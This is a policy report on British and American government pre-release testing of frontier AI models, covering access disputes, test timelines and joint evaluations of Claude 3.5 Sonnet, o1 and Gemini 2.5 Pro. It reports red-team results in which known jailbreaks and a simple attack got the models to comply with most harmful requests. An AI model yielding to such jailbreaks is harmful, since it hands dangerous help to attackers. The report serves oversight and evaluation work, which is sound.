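How much access developers should provide depends largely on whether they can control the risks. Charnock and colleagues think they mostly can, using monitored connections, expiring accounts, confidentiality agreements and secure rooms, all of which other industries already use. They argue that companies could offer grey-box access now, but concede that some of the more ambitious privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome to rely on at scale.

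*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives more weight to security. It lists dangers including stolen passwords and access left on after the test. Google supported the project, which covers only private evaluators. A government institute may be safer. AISI limits information to named groups of staff and uses code names for each main company and each pre-release test. But a developer may worry more about what a government could do with its secrets than about what a small non-profit could.

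There is still no agreed minimum level of access. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and Hurel and colleagues found no consensus among experts either.

### Two weeks before a launch

These kinds of access are less useful if the tester has no time to use them. In *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing it was piloting. Light, automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Standard tests, with some expert work and attempts to draw out hidden abilities, took one to two weeks. The most thorough tests took several weeks. A worrying result at one tier was supposed to trigger testing at the next.

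In an invented example using those durations, a developer gives AISI a new model on a Monday and plans to release it two weeks later, which leaves ten working days. AISI has both the public version and a helpful-only one.

| Working days | What the testers do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Connect to the model and check that the tests run properly |
| 2 to 4 | Run automated questions and agent tasks in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |
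| 5 to 8 | Follow up a surprisingly high biology score with specialists, while colleagues attack the safeguards |
| 9 and 10 | Check the results and report to the developer |

This is enough to find an obvious problem. The testers can compare the model with its predecessors and show the developer any attack that works. They cannot design a good test for an ability they had not expected, or run a proper uplift study in biology, which requires recruiting novices, giving only some of them the model and watching both groups attempt a long task. The specialists have four days for work that should take one to two weeks, so if they find nothing, it may be because they ran out of time. The developer also gets the report on the last working day before the launch, when fixing a serious fault would almost certainly mean a delay.

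Suppose that on day 8 the developer sends a new version with a revised filter and extra training to make it more useful. Most of the findings now describe a model that the developer will not release. The attacks on the old filter may fail against the new one, or the new filter may have a new gap. The testers have time to repeat perhaps 100 biology questions, and the score rises from 60 to 68. With so few questions, the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points either way (treating the two runs as separate samples), so they cannot tell whether the model has become more capable. They can report what they found in the earlier version and say that the final one is probably similar.

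This can happen without the developer intending it. But the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that such changes left testers open to a "bait-and-switch", in which the model they approve is very different from the one in the product. Small changes can affect a model's behaviour unpredictably and even override its safety features.

To save time, AISI designs its tests, has them reviewed and drafts the report before the model arrives, leaving gaps for the results. It has also considered doing most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier model that closely resembles the final one. That would give testers more time, but someone would have to show that the two models were similar enough, which AISI called an open scientific question.

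The EU's code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. In practice, testers have had much less. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week before Anthropic released it in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues, who think that testers with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious weaknesses. But a longer window gives the developer more time to change the model, so the version tested is more likely to differ from the one released. A developer could provide an early version for the slow tests and the final one for a last check, but it would then have to keep the final version unchanged while AISI checked it. Companies were already complaining in February 2024 about how long the tests took.

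## Reports in 2024 that developers had not given access

On 19 April 2024, two days after Michelle Donelan told the Commons that she could not say which models AISI was testing, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not given AISI any models to test before release. According to the summary of the story in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), Google DeepMind had allowed testing of its Gemini model before launch, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had yet to give AISI access to any unreleased model.

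Others soon repeated the claim. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, covered it in its newsletter that month. On 17 May the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access AISI requested. The MPs on the committee repeated the claim on 28 May. None of them added evidence, so the claim still depends on Politico's sources, which were better for some developers than for others.

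### The four developers

The claim that Google DeepMind gave access is the best supported. TIME's three sources said nine months later that AISI had tested Gemini Ultra before its launch. In AISI's fourth progress report, published on 20 May 2024, Ian Hogarth wrote that AISI had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed", as the chancellor had announced in the Budget. He did not name the model, but if it was Gemini Ultra, these accounts all agree. Britain also had a better claim to test Google DeepMind's models than any other developer's, because the company is based in London.

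Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. The Center for AI Safety said it was the most powerful model then available to the public and that AISI had no opportunity to test it before launch. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". He added that Anthropic was working with AISI on how governments might do it. Clark did not explicitly say that AISI had missed Claude 3, but he would have had good reason to mention a test if there had been one. This claim seems the most likely to be true of the three about missing access. It is also awkward for Anthropic, which had promised Britain "early or priority access" nine months before the launch.

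Clark reasonably described testing before release as difficult, since AISI was still recruiting and had not agreed terms with the companies. But Google seems to have managed it at about the same time.

The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. Politico cited four unnamed people close to the matter, who said that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and had not given AISI access to them. There is no statement from a named person at OpenAI comparable to Clark's remarks about his own company. The story also appeared more than three weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May, which left enough time for a short test. Nobody seems to have said publicly whether AISI got to run one. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote only that the missing access "may include" models like those behind the assistants that OpenAI and Google announced that week.

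Meta published the weights of the first Llama 3 models on 18 April, the day before the story. A later British test could not change the copies people had already downloaded.

Meta also gave the clearest reason. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that AI companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that "our principal relationship is with the U.S. AI Safety Institute". The Center for AI Safety wrote that Meta argued it should only have to comply with American regulations. Clegg's quoted words do not go that far, and the UK AISI's tests were not regulations.

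Clegg could have cited the testing statement in support, because it assigns the main role in outside testing to the country where the developer builds the model. Meta was also not among the three companies that had promised Britain access in June 2023. The Center for AI Safety objected that the United States had agreed to cooperate with Britain on testing. It had, but when the two governments announced their partnership on 2 April, the only joint test they promised was on a publicly accessible model.

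The weakness in Clegg's argument was that the American institute was in no better position to test Meta's models. According to TIME, the institute signed agreements that August for access to models before release, but these were with OpenAI and Anthropic. If Meta had a similar arrangement in April, neither side seems to have announced it.

People at other companies, whom the Center for AI Safety's summary does not name, gave two more reasons, which were that tests might leak trade secrets and delay launches. The dispute over access terms had shown that both worries were real, but they applied to Google as much as to its competitors.

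It is also unclear from the accounts whether any company had refused access, was still negotiating, or had offered less testing time than AISI wanted. The Ada Lovelace Institute described the missing access as "requested", which implies that AISI had asked for it. None of the accounts identifies which models AISI asked for, or when.

### Evidence that more companies were sharing

One participant in the online argument over what the companies had promised reported hearing privately from people at AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic that Politico had got the story wrong. They reportedly said that Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing models before release, and that they could not say more because information about unreleased models was secret.

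People in those jobs would have known, but the claim is anonymous and second-hand, and readers could not check it. Politico's four sources were also anonymous, though its journalists at least knew who they were. Secrecy also made it hard to correct either side, because anyone who proved that Anthropic or OpenAI was sharing an unreleased model would have revealed a product before its launch.

TechUK (2024), a trade body for British technology companies, explained in February that AISI would publish only selected results and would restrict anything proprietary or sensitive for national security. In its summary of AISI's third progress report, techUK wrote that testing before release had begun for companies "such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind". If that was accurate, Anthropic was already sharing a model before it launched Claude 3. However, AISI had not named any models when it announced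 the testing, and techUK may have supplied the names of two companies that had been at the summit.

Hogarth's statements leave it unclear how much access developers had given. In February he announced that AISI was testing models from leading companies, which suggests more than one. In May he mentioned only one frontier model, and added that there had been "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before release, which could mean access or just meetings.

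This was a month after a damaging story that only one company had cooperated, so Hogarth had good reason to mention a second if there was one. The most likely innocent explanation for his not doing so is that the chancellor had already made the first test public, and AISI did not feel free to disclose any others.

Both accounts could also be true if they were about different models. TIME reported that, according to Anthropic's launch documents, AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. Politico may therefore have been right that Anthropic launched Claude 3 without a British test, while the people defending the company in private were referring to its successor, which Anthropic could have been sharing within weeks.

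More companies had cooperated by the end of the year. In October, AISI referred to "several pre-deployment tests" without naming the models. Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, reported that officials said one of the 16 was OpenAI's and named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the companies that had come forward. TIME counted at least three models that AISI had tested before launch: Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

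The last two launched after April, so they do not contradict Politico's report. They suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI were giving access within months, whether or not they had done so before. Meta is on neither list, though neither was meant to be complete.

Politico's story was probably right about Claude 3. It was probably also right about OpenAI and Meta on the day it appeared, but this is less certain because that part relies on anonymous sources and the companies could still have granted access later. The story is not enough to support the Center for AI Safety's broader conclusion that companies "should not be trusted" to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. That conclusion assumes the companies made a clear commitment, which is disputed. After readers questioned this point, the newsletter's author rewrote its opening paragraph to describe the evidence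 more clearly.

### AISI's results for five unnamed models

On 20 May 2024, just before the second AI summit opened in Seoul, AISI (2024) published its first full set of test results. In April it had tested five language models that the public was already using, all from major developers. AISI called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

| Area | What AISI tried | What it found |
|---|---|---|
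| Cyberattacks | 83 hacking puzzles for high-school students, 12 for university students and 10 unpublished ones | The best models solved more than half of the school puzzles but made little progress on the university ones |
| Chemistry and biology | More than 600 unpublished questions written by experts | Most models did about as well as human specialists |
| Working alone | Software tasks that would take an expert under an hour, and others that could take from four to 20 hours | Two models completed 20–40% of the short tasks; none completed a long one |
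| Safeguards | Harmful questions, asked first plainly and then with simple jailbreaks | Asked plainly, one model complied with up to 28% of AISI's own questions; with jailbreaks, all four models in this test complied with almost every question at least once in five tries |

The school and university puzzles were public, so a model might have seen the answers in training. AISI wrote the ten unpublished puzzles to check for this. The models did about as well on them, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results.

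AISI also tested whether jailbreaks made the models less accurate, which would make their harmful answers less useful to an attacker. Testers applied the same jailbreaks to harmless questions on similar subjects, where they could mark the answers, and accuracy did not fall substantially. This suggests that the jailbroken models' harmful answers were also correct, but the evidence is indirect because AISI did not mark those answers for accuracy.

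The comparison with specialists is less reliable than it looks. The specialists had PhDs or relevant work experience, and could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question, but only two answered each question in basic biology, and only three did in two of the other areas. An automated grader marked the models' answers. It rarely passed a wrong answer as correct, but it often disagreed with human graders about partial credit. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the human graders was 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the human graders themselves. Answering questions is also only part of what it takes to make a weapon, and AISI said it was preparing tests of longer scientific tasks.

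These results were useful, but they could not show who had given access before release. Anyone can test a model that is already on the market. For the jailbreak tests, AISI used only the ordinary connection that developers offer to paying customers, so it could have done that work without any company's cooperation.

AISI identified the models only by colour. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models these were or whether AISI had used the latest versions. If Purple was Claude 3, for example, AISI would have tested it in April, a month after its public release, and readers would still not know whether Anthropic had also provided it in February. The number of models also became uncertain when AISI wrote in October that it had reported results for four, though it may have been counting only those whose safeguards it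 had tested.

AISI shared detailed findings with each model's developer so that the developer could improve it. Each developer therefore knew which colour represented its model. A person choosing a chatbot in May 2024 could learn that one of five leading models answered more than a quarter of some harmful questions without any attempt to trick it, but could not learn which model it was.

### The committee asks for names

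MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published their report eight days later. They praised AISI for recruiting well and quickly, and accepted that testing models already on sale was worthwhile. But they were "concerned by suggestions" that AISI had been unable to get access to unreleased models, which the government had set it up to test. They wrote that this, if true, would undermine AISI's mission and its ability to increase public trust in AI.

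The MPs did not claim to know whether the story was true. They had questioned ministers and officials during their inquiry, but their report cites only Politico for the claims about the four developers. It also includes testimony from Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, that nine developers had agreed to work with governments on testing before release.

The committee asked the government to publish:

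- which models AISI had tested before release, how it had tested them and a summary of what it found;
- whether developers had changed any model as a result, and whether any had declined to make a change that AISI asked for;
- which models AISI had been unable to get, and why;
- the name of any developer that had refused access, with its reasons.

The MPs asked the right questions. A list of tested models would have shown whether Politico was correct, but not whether the tests made anyone safer. The request about declined changes would have filled that gap, because under a voluntary arrangement a company could let AISI test everything and then ignore all of its findings. Asking for reasons also gave companies a chance to explain, for example, that they had offered a test on terms AISI rejected.

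The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee described the agreement more carefully in its report than in its press release. The report said that refusing access would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley Park. The press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), omits the word "reported". In it, Greg Clark, the committee's chair, said that the summit had produced an agreement that developers "would submit new models" to AISI. The testing statement contains no such undertaking.

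Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the publication asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology whether AISI had tested all the models that the companies had agreed to provide, but the department did not respond. A general election was coming, and the committee had addressed its recommendations to whichever government won it.

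### The government's reply

After Labour won the election, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the new government's response in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the MPs had asked. Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that AISI was working with multiple developers but that many of the details were commercially sensitive and the government could not publish them. Whittaker doesn't mention a list of models or any developer that had refused access.

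Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, another law firm's summary, also mentions no list or name, but it says work was continuing on "securing access agreements" with developers for testing before and after release. So 14 months after Bletchley, AISI still lacked some of the agreements it wanted. The government also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing.

Commercial sensitivity is a good reason to keep quiet about an unreleased model, because if ministers confirmed that AISI was testing one, competitors would learn that a launch was near. But the reason is weaker once the model is on sale. By January 2025 Claude 3 had been public for ten months, and it is hard to see what trade secret the government would have revealed by saying whether AISI had tested it before release. The findings might still have needed protection, especially any that described how to get past the safeguards.

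A better explanation for the silence may be that AISI depended on the companies' goodwill. TIME reported that officials thought it far better to keep the developers friendly than to antagonise them and risk losing access. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told the magazine, adding that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. Publicly naming a company that had refused access might have shamed it into cooperating, but it might also have made others warier of dealing with AISI. Protecting the access it had was a reasonable choice from the institute's point of view, but it left MPs unable to judge whether the voluntary arrangement was working.

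In January 2026, a minister still refused to give a "running commentary" when an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same access to their latest models before release as Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. Greg Clark had asked almost the same question in April 2024. Parallel Parliament records that the minister cited commercial and security sensitivities and said that AISI aimed to publish results where possible.

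This policy favours companies that do not cooperate, because they can withhold a model from AISI and say nothing, knowing that ministers will not name them. Companies that let AISI test a model can announce the testing at launch, as Anthropic and OpenAI did later in 2024.

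## The first joint British and American tests, 2024 to 2025

On 29 August 2024 the American institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models. Within four months, it and AISI had tested an unreleased model from each company and published the results.

### The agreements of August 2024

According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the American institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. This was more definite than anything in the testing statement. FedScoop noted that 16 companies, including these two, had earlier made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, but that the new agreements went further because they let the government review the models.

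The American institute also planned to work closely with AISI to suggest safety improvements to the two companies. MeriTalk quotes Anthropic as saying that AISI had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024 and passed the results to the American institute under the two governments' partnership. By the autumn, the American institute also had access to the model.

Neither the institute nor the companies seem to have published the memoranda. NIST's announcement does not define a "major" model or specify how long before a launch the testers would get one, which version they would get, or what would happen if they found a serious fault. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company could presumably stop cooperating without a penalty. The two sides probably settled practical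 terms in private, because the later tests would have been hard to run otherwise, but nobody outside could check whether a company was keeping to them.

### How the institutes tested

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024 under the same name as its June model, so we call the two the October Sonnet and the June Sonnet below. OpenAI released o1, which works through problems at length before answering, on 5 December. The institutes tested the October Sonnet and o1 before launch.

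"Joint" slightly overstates how closely the British and American AI Safety Institutes worked. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that they ran "separate but complementary tests". Each institute had its own staff and tasks, and the two compared methods and helped each other interpret the findings.

In most of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what it had done so far. The model proposed an action, such as running a command, and the software carried it out on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result. This continued until the model succeeded, ended its attempt or reached a limit, which was 100 messages in the American hacking tests.

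A model can fail such a test because of a fault in the testers' software, so staff first tried everything out on practice tasks and fixed what they could, but they missed some problems. In some of the British hacking tests, the October Sonnet found the right answer but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous. AISI's staff found those cases by hand and counted them as correct.

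The institutes compared each new model with ones the public could already use, to see what it would add to the abilities already available to an attacker. The comparison models were the June Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview (an early version of o1), plus the October Sonnet when the institutes tested o1. In the technical report on the October Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained that they had tuned their agents mainly for the two Sonnet models. This could make the October Sonnet look more capable than its OpenAI rivals, but in a safety test it is better to overestimate a new model's abilities than to underestimate them.

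The main scores are below, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

| Test | October Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| American hacking tests: 40 public challenges, ten tries at each | 32.5% (35%) | 45% ± 8 (35% ± 8) |
| British hacking tests, "technical non-expert" level, ten tries | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| British hacking tests, "apprentice" level, ten tries | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| American tests of improving machine-learning models | 57% ± 7 (46% ± 5) | 48% ± 4 (49% ± 7) |
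| British software engineering tasks | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| British general reasoning tasks | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

A model passed a hacking challenge if it succeeded in any of its ten tries. The figures after "±" are standard errors, which mostly reflect how much a score might have changed if the testers had picked different tasks of the same kind. Most of the gaps between models are too small to mean much.

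These scores are now out of date. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* ranks the October Sonnet 157th of 248 models, down from third of 80 when Anthropic released it.

### The October Sonnet

AISI gave the model 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them unpublished. In each one, the model had to get into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. Experts had rated the challenges by the skill level they required. The "apprentice" level, for example, means one to three years of work in cybersecurity.

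The October Sonnet solved only one more apprentice challenge than the June Sonnet, five of 14 (36%) compared with four (29%). The Americans also found no measurable difference between the October Sonnet and the best comparison model on their 40 public challenges.

A low score alone does not show whether a model could succeed with a little human help, so AISI learned more by helping the model with three challenges it had failed. It still failed all three. One required it to exploit three weaknesses in a system. The model consistently found two of them, but even with hints it showed no sign of being able to break the cryptography, which was the core of the task. In another, the testers told it which method to use and supplied the outline of the code, but its attack still did not work. In the third, it correctly planned how to misdirect traffic on a network but could not carry out the plan.

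Only the American testers published results in biology. AISI wrote that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", which suggests that it had findings to publish. The American testers used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical laboratory research. The model did worse than PhD-level experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, but roughly matched them on reading tables.

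On questions about DNA and protein sequences, the October Sonnet scored below the experts by itself and slightly above them once the testers let it write and run code with standard biology software. Anyone with some programming skill could have given it the same tools, so a test of the model alone would have understated the abilities the public was about to get. But the questions were about ordinary research, not weapons, and the testers suggested that uplift studies in a real laboratory would be a better guide to the danger.

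In the American tests of AI development, the agent had to improve a machine-learning model, such as one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant matching the best human result. The October Sonnet averaged 57% and the June Sonnet 46% (48% in the technical report's summary), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The clearest results concerned the safeguards. AISI had used a publicly known technique to write a jailbreak for the June Sonnet, and it tried the same prompt, unchanged, on the October model. The October Sonnet complied with 78% of a public set of harmful requests on the first attempt and with 98% at least once in five attempts. On AISI's private questions about crime, the figures were 72% and 85%. The jailbreak hardly affected the model's accuracy on difficult science questions, which stayed at about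 60%, so an attacker could have used it without making the model noticeably less capable. A different, very simple attack raised the model's compliance with harmful multi-step tasks from 13% to 84%.

The American results were similar. Without a jailbreak, 98% of the model's answers to harmful requests got the lowest mark for helpfulness. With any of four jailbreaks, at least half got one of the top two marks out of five.

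AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting harmful answers. Both institutes added that other public models had the same weakness. The June Sonnet had complied with almost 99% of the public set at the first attempt, compared with 78% for the October version. AISI had tuned the jailbreak to the June model, and it warned that the newer model's lower score might only mean that the prompt had not transferred perfectly.

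The Americans needed an AI model to grade the harmful answers and worried that an ordinary one would refuse to read them, so they used a "helpful-only" version of the October Sonnet. Anthropic had therefore given them access to a model that was not available to the public. The institutes describe that version only as a grader and do not report using it to measure dangerous abilities.

### o1

The technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covered hacking, biology and software but not safeguards. This may be because the version the institutes had lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public model, and attacking unfinished safeguards would have revealed little about the finished ones.

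The early version also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers rewrote their instructions and added ways for the agent to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. One British test, which asked the model to notice when its tools were faulty, suggests that the problem was serious. The tested o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September. The low score probably reflects the unfinished version or the way it worked with AISI's software, rather than a large drop in ability between the two models.

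Even so, o1 solved 18 of the 40 American hacking challenges, including every one that any comparison model solved. The best comparison model solved 14. Three of the challenges that only o1 solved involved cryptography. It was reliable on just one of these, which it solved in all ten tries. It solved another in three of ten tries and the last in only one.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* treated cryptography as the exception and reported that o1 otherwise performed largely on a par with the models already available. On the British apprentice challenges it scored lower than the October Sonnet, 36% to 46%. (The summary in the technical report gives both models 46%, but the detailed results and NIST's announcement agree on 36% for o1.)

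In biology, o1 scored below human experts on four of the five sets of questions and about the same as them on the fifth, which covered tables. On cloning, it matched the experts when the testers asked each question 20 times and took its most common answer. The American testers also removed the multiple-choice options from 200 of the sequence questions to see whether models had been working backwards from them. Scores mostly fell, which suggests that the models had been doing so. But many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the correct length was 379, and the automatic marking gave no credit for close answers.

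Specialists from the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. A private evaluator would have struggled to bring in these people, which supports Sunak's case for government testing.

The December tests also produced new scores for the older models, some very different from November's. On the machine-learning tasks, the October Sonnet fell from 57% to 49% and the June Sonnet from 46% to 30%. The testers used the same version of the June Sonnet both times, but the Americans had changed the number of attempts and the limits on each one, and the December results covered eight tasks instead of nine. The resulting 16-point drop in the June Sonnet's score was larger than the 11-point gap between the two models in November. Tests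 this sensitive to their setup can detect a large jump in ability, but they would be a poor basis for a rule such as requiring developers to hold back any model that scores above 50%.

### Whether the results could have changed a release

Both developers received the institutes' initial findings before launch. The institutes published their results on the October Sonnet on 19 November, four weeks after its release, and those on o1 on 18 December, 13 days after its release. The findings could therefore affect a release only through the developer, since outsiders had not seen them and could not use them to press for a delay.

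Each company disclosed the tests at launch. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentioned them, as did OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), which added that the evaluations were "not included in this report". Customers could therefore learn that two governments had tested a version of o1, but the findings were not available to them on the day it came out.

The institutes said only that they had access for a "limited period". Many models have had outside tests of unknown length, according to the blogger miclchen, whose *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collected the access times that developers and testers had disclosed. If the Americans received the October Sonnet under their August agreement, they had it for less than eight weeks, and perhaps much less. The technical report describes the tested version as "released on October 10", 12 days before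 the launch, without explaining the date. The date may be a mistake, or it may be when Anthropic finished that version.

AISI wrote that it did not have time to assess the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities. Both institutes expected users to find better ways to draw out the October Sonnet's abilities and get past its safeguards.

The capability scores gave little reason for a delay, since neither model was far ahead of those already on sale. The results on safeguards were more serious. Before Anthropic released its new model on 22 October, it learned that known attacks still worked on it. Anthropic may have made changes before the release, but neither the technical report nor NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* mentions a fix. TIME observed two months later that AISI often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings.

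Anthropic had a reasonable case for releasing the new model. Its June model was already on sale and at least as easy to jailbreak, as were other companies' models, so holding the new one back would have protected hardly anyone. This argument works for a model that adds little to what an attacker can already do, but not for a much more capable one. A developer that relies on it also has no reason to improve its safeguards as long as its competitors' are equally weak.

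The institutes wrote that nobody should read their results as an indication of whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release", leaving that decision entirely to the developers.

Better evidence that government testing led to repairs came in September 2025. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had published accounts of specific security improvements they made because of evaluations by the American center (by then called CAISI) in partnership with AISI. These accounts show that developers sometimes acted on government testers' findings. However, the evaluations covered later systems, so the accounts do not show what happened to the weaknesses of October 2024. The UK government later also credited AISI with helping developers fix faults.

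### Partnerships and totals in 2025

Britain signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 and one with OpenAI in July, both mainly about using AI in the economy and public services, and announced a partnership with Google DeepMind in December. Neither memorandum required the company to give access to unreleased models. An MP asked Kanishka Narayan, the junior technology minister, to assess how compulsory testing before release would affect the risk to the public. He gave no assessment in his answer on 28 October, but said that AISI tested models before and after deployment "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers", according to Parallel Parliament.

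In its review of 2025, AISI wrote that developers kept working with it because its evaluations were rigorous and reproducible. That may well be true, but it is also what one would expect an institute that had to persuade companies to take part to say. Officials had already acknowledged that persuasion had limits. In November 2024, Hersey reported that AISI wanted to work with more companies and that the government's promised legislation would make this easier.

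The government cited the number of models tested as a measure of progress. AISI had tested 16 after its first year, according to TIME, which linked to *Our First Year*, a review by the institute's director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung. By October 2025, the total was over 30, according to Narayan.

These totals show that AISI was busy and gaining experience, and it had tested enough models to follow changes over time. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. For tracking such changes, it hardly matters whether AISI tested a model the week before its launch or the week after.

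Nobody can tell from the totals whether developers were doing what ministers said they had agreed to do, because the totals combine tests before and after release. The five models that the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested in April 2024 were already public, as it made clear at the time. If a company refused to share a new model and AISI tested it a week after launch, using the access that any customer can buy, the total would rise by one, just as it would if the company had cooperated.

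By January 2025 outsiders could identify only the three pre-release tests that TIME had listed, or four if the June and October versions of Sonnet count separately. It is unclear whether AISI counts them that way, or whether o1 was among the 16, since OpenAI had not yet released it when officials gave that figure. The other tests could have come before or after release.

A measure of compliance would start with a list of every frontier model that the companies at Bletchley had launched. For each one, AISI would state whether it had the model before release, for how many days and in what version. In May 2024 the MPs on the science committee asked which models AISI had tested and which it had been refused. The answer would have supplied much of that list, but the government published a total instead.

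## Gemini 2.5 Pro and testing after release, 2025

In August 2025, Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after launching the model. Journalists had first asked about this almost five months earlier.

### The March launch

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental". Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu (2025), described it in *Gemini 2.5* as the company's most intelligent model. That day, developers could use it in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models, and paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini app. Google opened it to the app's free users on 29 March, according to Tech Newsday's *Google Rolls Out Latest “Most Intelligent” AI To All Users* (2025).

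Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, said on 3 April that this was because the release was experimental. She said Google used such releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve the model before the production launch, when it would publish the card. She added that Google had already run safety tests.

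A spokesperson had told Fortune much the same the day before. In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) quote the spokesperson as saying that the model had been through "pre-release testing", but Google ran both kinds of test the spokesperson mentioned. One kind, "assurance evaluations", is done by Google staff outside the team that builds the model. Fortune also asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model. The spokesperson did not answer, although Google had given AISI earlier versions of Gemini.

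### What Google disclosed, April to June

Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. The card states that a range of evaluations had taken place "prior to release", but it does not mention outside testers or give results for dangerous capabilities. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports two explanations suggested by Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or it might have finished them and held back the results until a fuller launch.

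On 28 April Google added the missing results and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. A passage in the updated card makes Bankston's first explanation more plausible than Doshi's remarks suggest. Google sets an alert threshold well below each level of ability that it considers dangerous. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of tests will not reach the dangerous level. In the 9 May version, Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any of those levels. So under its own rules, Google could have launched Gemini 2.5 before finishing the full set of tests.

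That confidence was only partly justified. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach any dangerous level, but it crossed the alert threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks, and Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its safeguards. Google did not disclose whether it learned this before or after 25 March. A government tester would have wanted this result before hundreds of millions of people could use the model.

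The fullest account came in June, in Google's technical report on the model family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). A small set of outside groups had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". Google described them as civil society and commercial organisations and paid them for their time. The report mentioned no government body.

These groups mainly tested a version called Preview 05-06, which Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025)* dates to 6 May, six weeks after the first release. They could send the model questions through AI Studio and turn its safety filters down or off, as ordinary AI Studio users could. They did not test the final version. On Google's own set of hacking challenges, the March and May versions each solved four of the 12 hardest, and by June Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six. The increase could be due to chance, since there were only 12 challenges, or to giving the model more attempts,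 but the outside groups may have tested a model less capable of hacking than the one Google finally put on general sale.

The timing mattered most where Google relied on outsiders for tests it did not do itself. Its own experts asked the model open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Google tested the model on chemical weapons only with multiple-choice questions. An outside group filled this gap by having specialists in subjects such as biology, chemistry and logistics play attackers, who used the model to plan a mission with limited resources and a deadline. Graders then judged whether the plan would work. The model often gave accurate information, but its steps were too general for an attacker to act on.

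The result was reassuring, but if the group first saw the model in May, nobody had run a test like it when the public got access in March. Some outside testing may have started earlier, since Google mentioned external testers in April and wrote that they had worked on "early versions", but it has not published start dates.

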